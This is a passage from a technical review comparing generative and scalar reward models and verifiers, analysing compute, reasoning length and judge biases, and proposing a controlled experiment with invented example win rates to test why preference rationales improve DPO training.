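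The study compared three kinds of verifier. A discriminative verifier outputs a score, a direct generative verifier answers "Yes" or "No", and a reasoning verifier writes a rationale before that answer. The direct version did about as well as the discriminative one or slightly better, so turning the score into a word made little difference. Adding rationales improved performance substantially, but in the main results the reasoning verifier's scores were each averaged over 32 rationales.

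The best-known figures from this work also combine several sources of improvement. The share of abstract algebra problems solved rose from 37.9%, for a single solution with no verifier, to 53.5%. Choosing among candidates with a discriminative verifier raised it to 50.0%, and the reasoning verifier added the last 3.5 points, using 32 rationales per candidate. On college mathematics, the share solved was 56.1% with the reasoning verifier and 53.0% with the discriminative one, and even a single rationale could beat the discriminative score. Voting also helped on GSM8K, where two votes were enough to beat a single rationale generated without sampling.

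Zhang and colleagues also report that on MATH, a set of competition problems, the reasoning verifier needed 6.4 times fewer candidate solutions to match the discriminative one. It needed 5 solutions instead of 32, but generated 160 rationales to check them. With a 200-token problem, 300-token solutions and 300-token rationales, checking 32 solutions takes the discriminative verifier $32{,}000N$ operations, and checking 5 takes the reasoning verifier about $101{,}000N$. For their 9-billion-parameter verifier, writing fewer solutions makes up for this difference only if the model that writes them has more than about 38 billion parameters. The solutions came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose size Google has not published.

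Verifiers also did better when the model writing their training rationales was given a correct solution, although the verifiers were never given one. If the two sets of rationales were similar in length, the gain required no extra computation at inference, which suggests that it came from the rationales' content.

### Scalar and generative reward models

Later comparisons use stronger models and better data, but they do not give scalar and generative reward models equal compute. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 human-labeled pairs and trained both kinds of model on them. Their best scalar models, built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, a test for models used as judges. Generative models trained on the same data did better. Using the same data controls for the preference data, but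 a generative model also uses more compute for each verdict.

They also explain why RewardBench, the source of many of the figures above, is a poor test for comparing strong models. The best models score above 95%, which leaves little room to show a difference. In some mathematics pairs, the correct solution puts its answer in a box and the wrong one puts it after a "# Answer" heading, so a scalar model that learned to prefer boxes could score well without checking any mathematics. The benchmark would then understate the advantage of a model that does check.

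Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, argue that it matters how a judge allocates its tokens, because a judge that considers every criterion at once may examine none of them closely. Their model first picks a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems. In a second turn, it rereads the responses with those problems in mind and gives a verdict. They train it on labels alone, with a penalty for breaking the two-turn format.

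Jiao and colleagues report the best overall results on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. But the scalar models in their comparison have different base models and training data. The scalar model with 7 billion parameters averages 73.9%, the one with 20 billion 73.6%, and the one with 70 billion 66.5%. Because scalar models vary this much, a generative model's lead over them is weak evidence about the effect of writing rationales.

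Using extra compute to write text before a verdict does not guarantee a higher score. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, by their average score on five benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-8B, a scalar model, scored 76.5%. Six open generative models, which write text before each verdict, scored between 65.2% and 75.9%, even though one of them has 16 billion parameters. The paper's own generative model, Mix-GRM, scored 79.4%, but Skywork-Reward still led it by about two points on both versions of RewardBench. The models have different base models and different training data, ranging from about 30,000 examples to 2.5 million.

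A generative judge uses more compute than a scalar model of the same size because it also writes a rationale. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter judge reads an 800-token pair and writes 1,000 tokens, while a scalar model scores the two responses separately and reads 1,000 tokens in total. With the same compute, the scalar model could have about 14 billion parameters. If the judge writes 3,200 tokens, as Hong and colleagues' long-thinking judge did on RM-Bench, the scalar model could have 32 billion.

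The main comparisons control for different things:

| Comparison | What is the same | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| RDPO with original or shuffled rationales | Base model, pairs and texts | Equal |
| Critique models trained on their own or a larger model's critiques (Ankner and colleagues) | Base model and pairs | About equal in use |
| Thinking or three combined judgments (Jayarao and colleagues) | Model and test pairs | Higher for the three judgments |
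| RDPO or DPO | Base model and dataset | Higher for RDPO per pair, lower for the same win rate |
| Critique or scalar models (Ankner and colleagues) | Base model and pairs | Higher for critiques |
| Reasoning or discriminative verifiers (*Generative Verifiers*) | Base model and candidate solutions | Higher for reasoning |
| Generative or scalar models (*HelpSteer3-Preference*) | Preference data | Higher for generative models in use |
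| Mix-GRM or Skywork-Reward (*Beyond Length Scaling*) | Model size | Higher for Mix-GRM in use |
| Two-turn or scalar models (*Think Twice*) | Benchmarks | Not controlled |

The missing comparison is between a generative reward model and a scalar one trained on the same pairs and made large enough to use the same number of FLOPs. Ankner and colleagues' result for chat and safety comes closest. In that result, the scalar model did worse even though it used more compute at inference.

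### Where longer reasoning helps

The benefit of thinking varies with the question and the size of the judge. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when Jayarao and colleagues turned it on:

| Category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | +19.1 | +6.6 | +1.0 |
| Hard chat | +2.1 | +13.5 | +18.7 |
| Safety | +0.3 | +0.1 | +3.5 |
| Reasoning | +18.8 | +21.1 | +19.0 |

On ordinary chat, the largest model was already right 95% of the time, so thinking could correct few errors. On hard chat, the smallest model stayed below 50% with or without thinking, which suggests that it could not judge those pairs however long it reasoned. Thinking seems to help most when a question is difficult for the model but not beyond its ability.

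Longer reasoning can also spoil a correct verdict. On 4.0% of the hard chat pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model was right without thinking but wrong with it, while the reverse was true on 22.5%. Thinking did make the model harder to mislead with padding. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model lengthen the rejected responses, it kept its original verdict 83% of the time with thinking and 74% without.

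Outside mathematics and code, training may remove much of the advantage of reasoning. The judges in *Reward Reasoning Model* were all trained on labels, and they gained from reasoning mainly in those two subjects. Jayarao and colleagues' judges had no such training. An untrained judge may need to work out for each verdict what a trained judge has already learned about good answers.

The form of the reasoning matters as well as its length. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues rewrote training rationales in two ways. A breadth rationale combines criteria from several independently written judgments. For the kidney pair, it might cover directness, completeness and padding. A depth rationale first solves the task, here by working out which organs secrete the hormones, and then judges the responses against a few criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each kind, then continued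 with reinforcement learning on labels. Their mixed version, Mix-GRM, used breadth for matters of preference and depth for questions with a correct answer:

| Training rationales | Preference, before RL | Correctness, before RL | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Breadth | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Depth | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
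| Mixed | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, each kind of rationale helped on one type of question and hurt on the other. The number of tokens does not easily explain this, since extra tokens of either kind should help on both types of question or hurt on both. The result is consistent with the earlier account of width and depth.

After reinforcement learning, the depth model, which had learned to solve a task before judging it, matched the breadth model on preference questions and stayed 6 points ahead on correctness. Its training was therefore the better preparation overall, even though it had looked worse for preference questions at first. The mixed model, which had learned to adjust its reasoning to the question, still beat the depth model by 1.6 points on preference and 1.0 on correctness.

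## An experiment that could separate the explanations

Compared with DPO, RDPO adds a supervised loss, uses more compute and trains the model on text about each pair. To separate these effects, an experiment needs several training runs, or arms, that use the same pairs and differ only in what accompanies the labels. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues used a similar design, keeping the answers fixed and changing only the critiques.

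### The training arms

Every arm starts from the same open 7-billion-parameter model, which has had one supervised pass over the chosen responses, and trains on 12,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The model generates its own rationales of about 60 tokens each, so any gain can't come from a stronger teacher.

- Labels only is ordinary DPO.
- Chosen-response loss adds a supervised loss on a random stretch of the chosen response, as long as that pair's rationale.
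- Original rationales is RDPO.
- Shuffled rationales is RDPO after similar pairs have swapped rationales.
- Verdict only replaces each rationale with equally long text that says which response is better and gives no reason.
- Quality statement replaces it with equally long text about what makes answers good in general, without mentioning either response.
- Matched compute is DPO with the same training compute as RDPO. One version uses about 20,000 pairs, and another repeats the original 12,000.

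When Just and colleagues shuffled rationales between unrelated prompts, the damage was so great that we can learn little from the result about the value of the originals. A gentler method groups pairs by task type, prompt length and which response is longer, then swaps rationales within each group. The kidney rationale might go to another short factual question on which the shorter answer won. But "direct, while the other is padded" would probably be true there too, so the shuffled arm would still contain some correct reasons. Experimenters should therefore check a sample of the swapped rationales and report how many still fit.

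If all 12,000 pairs carried the same verdict-only sentence, the model would soon predict it perfectly and learn nothing more from it. The added text would then match the rationales in token count but not in training signal. Using thousands of paraphrases would reduce this problem, and recording the loss on the added text would show how much of it remained.

The quality statements should mention each virtue as often as the rationales do. If 30% of the rationales mention conciseness as a virtue, 30% of the statements should too. The model in this arm then learns the same general lessons, including "be brief", without being given an explanation of any particular choice.

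Each arm also needs a weight $\gamma$ for its added loss. The fairest approach is to average that loss over tokens and try the same few weights in every arm, using prompts that are not in the final test.

### What each view predicts

In this table, "full" means the same gain over labels only as the original rationales produce:

| Arm | Explanation | Computation | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
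| Labels only | None | None | None |
| Chosen-response loss | None | None | Full |
| Original rationales | Full | Full | Full |
| Shuffled rationales | Little, or harm | Full | Most |
| Verdict only | None | Full | Some |
| Quality statement | Some, from general lessons | Full | Some |
| Matched compute | Little | Full | Little |
| Reward model with filler | None | Some, from width alone | None |
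| Reward model with rationale-free reasoning | Less than full | Full | Little |

An RDPO model writes no rationale when it answers, so for the responding model the computation column refers only to training compute. The most informative baseline for this model is the chosen-response loss. It adds no explanation and almost no compute, so only the training-signal view predicts that it will match the original rationales. If the quality statements match the original rationales instead, the content matters but the explanation of each pair doesn't.

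The last two rows need a generative reward model. The filler arm replaces each rationale with an equally long row of dots. A second filler arm should prevent the dots from attending to the pair, since Baherwani and colleagues found gains even from filler that could not have helped process the question. In the shuffled arm, each borrowed rationale should be edited to name the correct response. Otherwise, the test could not separate the effect of missing reasons from the effect of wrong verdicts.

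In this version, by contrast, the computation view predicts that verdict-only text will not improve a reward model. When a judge begins with "Response A is better", its verdict is already fixed, so the other 50 or so tokens come too late to affect it.

The rationale-free judge is trained on labels with reinforcement learning. A judge taught with rationales should go through the same reinforcement learning afterwards, so that the experiment doesn't also compare training methods.

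### A worked example

Suppose that every arm answers the same test prompts and a judge compares its answers with those of one fixed opponent, the model after its supervised pass. These win rates are invented:

| Arm | Win rate against the opponent |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 58% |
| Matched compute | 59% |
| Chosen-response loss | 61% |
| Verdict only | 62% |
| Quality statement | 64% |
| Original rationales | 66% |
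| Shuffled rationales | 52% |

The rationales add 8 points to labels only. Write $W$ for a win rate, with subscripts for original rationales ($R$), verdict only ($V$), chosen-response loss ($C$) and labels only ($L$). The gain then splits into

$$W_R - W_L = \underbrace{(W_C - W_L)}_{\text{signal: } 3} + \underbrace{(W_V - W_C)}_{\text{verdict: } 1} + \underbrace{(W_R - W_V)}_{\text{reasons: } 4}.$$

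On these numbers, the quality statements recover 2 of the 4 points gained, so only the other 2 seem to depend on explaining the particular pair. Judging by the matched-compute arm, extra training compute contributes at most about 1 point. Comparing the original rationales only with the shuffled ones would have suggested a benefit of 14 points.

The three parts always add up to 8 because the intermediate win rates cancel, so the split could be wrong even though the total is right. If verdict-only text is easier to predict than the chosen response, it supplies less training signal, and the part labelled "verdict" could be negative.

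The gain credited to each addition also depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose another arm uses both the rationales and the chosen-response loss, and wins 67%. The chosen-response loss then adds 3 points on its own but only 1 on top of the rationales, while the rationales add 8 points on their own and 6 on top of the loss. Together they add 9 points, less than the 11-point sum of their separate gains. This would happen if both additions limited the same drift, which needs correcting only once. Effects can also reinforce each other, for example if a model can use rationales only after other supervision has stabilized its training. The combined arm is easy to run and shows how much the two effects overlap.

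Win rates also compress large differences. A ten-point rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds of winning, while one from 85% to 95% adds 1.21. Comparing the arms against an opponent of similar strength keeps this distortion small.

### How many prompts

The standard formula for the number of prompts, which *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) applies to a different judging problem, is

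$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s_0 + 0.84\,s_1}{d}\right)^2.$$

Here $d$ is the difference to detect, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the standard deviations of a single result without and with that difference. Both are about 0.5 for a win rate near 50%. The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $d$. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% therefore takes $(2.8 \times 0.5 / 0.05)^2 = 784$ prompts.

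| Difference | One win rate against 50% | Two arms, if their results are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 196 | 392 |
| 5 points | 784 | 1,568 |
| 3 points | about 2,180 | about 4,360 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 39,200 |

With the 512 prompts that Just and colleagues used, the smallest difference detectable at 80% power is 6.2 points. A real 5-point difference would reach significance about 62% of the time, and a real 3-point difference only 27%. Their test can establish that RDPO beats DPO by 10 points, but it can't reliably rank two kinds of rationale that differ by 2 or 3. Detecting larger effects takes far fewer prompts. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of judges that favor their own answers, calculated that about 114 observations would be enough to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power.

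The last column of the table is too pessimistic when both arms answer the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference on each prompt, because models tend to do well on the same prompts. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference halves and 784 prompts are again enough to detect 5 points. Detecting the 1-point "verdict" part of the worked example would still take 19,600 prompts, so the experiment could not distinguish it from zero.

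Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance. The analysis has to treat the four answers as one group because they are not independent observations. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make error bars a third of the correct size.

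The experiment has nine arms, counting the combined arm and both versions of matched compute. These allow 36 pairwise comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply Holm's correction, which tests the strongest result against 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. With 36 comparisons, detecting that result takes about twice as many prompts as it would without the correction. Choosing four comparisons in advance reduces the increase to about 40%. Those four would compare the original rationales with labels only, chosen-response loss, verdict only and quality statement.

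### Training seeds and learning curves

None of these figures includes variation between training runs. Two runs of the same arm can produce different models because the data order is random. If the win rates of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, an experiment with three runs per arm can detect differences no smaller than about 4.6 points, however many prompts the test has. With five runs per arm, the limit is about 3.5 points. Using the same data order for matching runs in each arm may cancel some of this noise.

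The experiment would run each of nine arms five times on UltraFeedback and five times on a second dataset described below, for a total of 90 runs. Each run would take at most about 48 minutes on an H100 chip, so all 90 would take up to 72 hours. Judging 45 models on 2,180 prompts, with two orders of presentation and three judges, would require nearly 590,000 judgments.

Each run should be tested at several points in training, such as after 1,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 pairs. Just and colleagues found that DPO got worse with more data on UltraFeedback, yet they compared RDPO with a DPO model trained on all 12,000 pairs. Part of RDPO's lead there may come from testing DPO after its peak. If rationales mainly limit drift, their advantage should grow as DPO training continues. If they mainly identify what the annotators cared about, it should shrink as labels accumulate, except where the data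 are confounded.

### Judges

More prompts don't remove disagreement between judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline and separated the sources of variance. With $n_j$ judges and unlimited prompts, the smallest difference that stands out from the noise is

$$1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_{sj}^2 / n_j},$$

where $\sigma_{sj}^2$ measures how much the judges disagree about particular systems. Anand's estimate of 0.0011 gives about 9.2 points for one judge and 6.5 for two. With 500 prompts, the figures are 10.1 and 7.5. Of 53 published win-rate gains that Anand collected, 70% were smaller than the one-judge limit for a benchmark of ordinary size.

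With 784 prompts, a researcher can learn whether one particular judge prefers an arm's answers by 5 points, whereas Anand's limit concerns whether judges in general would. The limit may be too strict for arms that share a base model, because their answers differ less than those of Anand's systems, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to much newer models. It is also based on only the 11 systems that remained after incomplete data were removed.

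Answer order also matters. In the same experiment, a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first, so every pair needs judging in both orders. Only about 16% of the papers Anand audited controlled for order.

The judges should come from different model families, and none from the family that supplied the base model or labeled the pairs. In a separate test where judges scored single answers, Anand found that they disagreed about twice as much across families as within them, so several judges from one family are less independent than they seem. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared three judges, which all ranked five models in the same order but gave widely different win rates. Mistral Large won 28% of comparisons when Claude 3 Opus judged, 33% when GPT-4 did and 46% when it judged itself. This variation may be acceptable for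 a leaderboard, but splitting a gain into parts depends on the size of each difference.

Random errors by the judge also shrink real differences. Suppose the judge agrees with people 80% of the time, whichever answer they prefer. If people prefer an arm's answers 55% of the time, the judge will prefer them $0.8 \times 55 + 0.2 \times 45 = 53\%$ of the time. The margin above 50% shrinks from 5 points to 3, so detecting it takes 2,180 prompts instead of 784. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a human-labeled sample to correct for both kinds of error.

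The correction has to allow for error rates that differ between arms. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which a student tests a prompt that makes feedback plainer and shorter. The judge rewards length, so the prompt appears not to help. The student then labels 15 outputs from each condition without knowing which condition produced them, and a statistical correction uses those labels to estimate how the judge errs. If rationales shorten answers, the same bias could hide their benefit. An RDPO experiment would need far more than 15 labels per arm to detect a difference of a few points.

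### Length

The judge's instructions should not ask for concise answers, as those in the RDPO experiments did. Even then, judges tend to have their own preferences about length. Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model to be brief or detailed, and its win rate against its own normal answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a regression to the judge's decisions:

$$P(\text{win on prompt } x) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi \tanh(\Delta / s) + \psi\gamma_x\big).$$

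Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the opponent, $\Delta$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ reflects the prompt's difficulty. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging over prompts gives the length-controlled win rate. For example, if $\theta$ is 0.2 and short answers add 0.4 on an average prompt, the raw win rate is $\sigma(0.6)$, or 65%, and the length-controlled rate is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%.

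With the correction, the GPT-4 model's range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Length still has some effect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that asking another model for different lengths moved its length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%. The correction is most needed when one arm's answers are nearly always much shorter, as RDPO's were on Orca, but it is also least reliable then, because there are few answers of equal length to compare and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

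Length control can also remove a real effect of content if the model learned from the rationales to leave out padding. The experiment should therefore report win rates with and without length control for every arm. The quality statements mention conciseness as often as the original rationales do, so comparing the two also helps show how much of the gain comes from learning to be concise.

### Changing the spurious features

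In the second dataset, the experimenter creates the reason for each preference. Self-written rationales are guesses about why someone preferred a response, so the true reasons might help even if these rationales don't. To create the reasons, a model adds one fault to a good answer, such as a factual error, an ignored instruction or an irrelevant paragraph. The original answer is the chosen response, and the rationale names the fault. The faults are of several kinds so that no single sentence explains every pair.

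The experimenter then adds a misleading cue. In 90% of the training pairs, only the good answer has bullet points. In the test pairs, only the faulty answer does. This is the text equivalent of the color swap that Hwang and colleagues used with robots. In a second version, the cue appears in 100% of the training pairs, so no one can tell from the labels alone whether faults or bullet points decide the preference.

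This test needs no judge, because a DPO model implicitly scores a response by $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the good answer scores higher. If rationales help because of what they say, accuracy should fall least with the original rationales. If they only add training signal, it should fall about as much with the original rationales as with the chosen-response loss. A fall in every arm would be harder to interpret, because RDPO's loss doesn't require the model to base its preference on the reason it learns to write. Running the same pairs through a reward model that reads or writes the rationale before judging would help show whether the reasons or the loss caused the fall.
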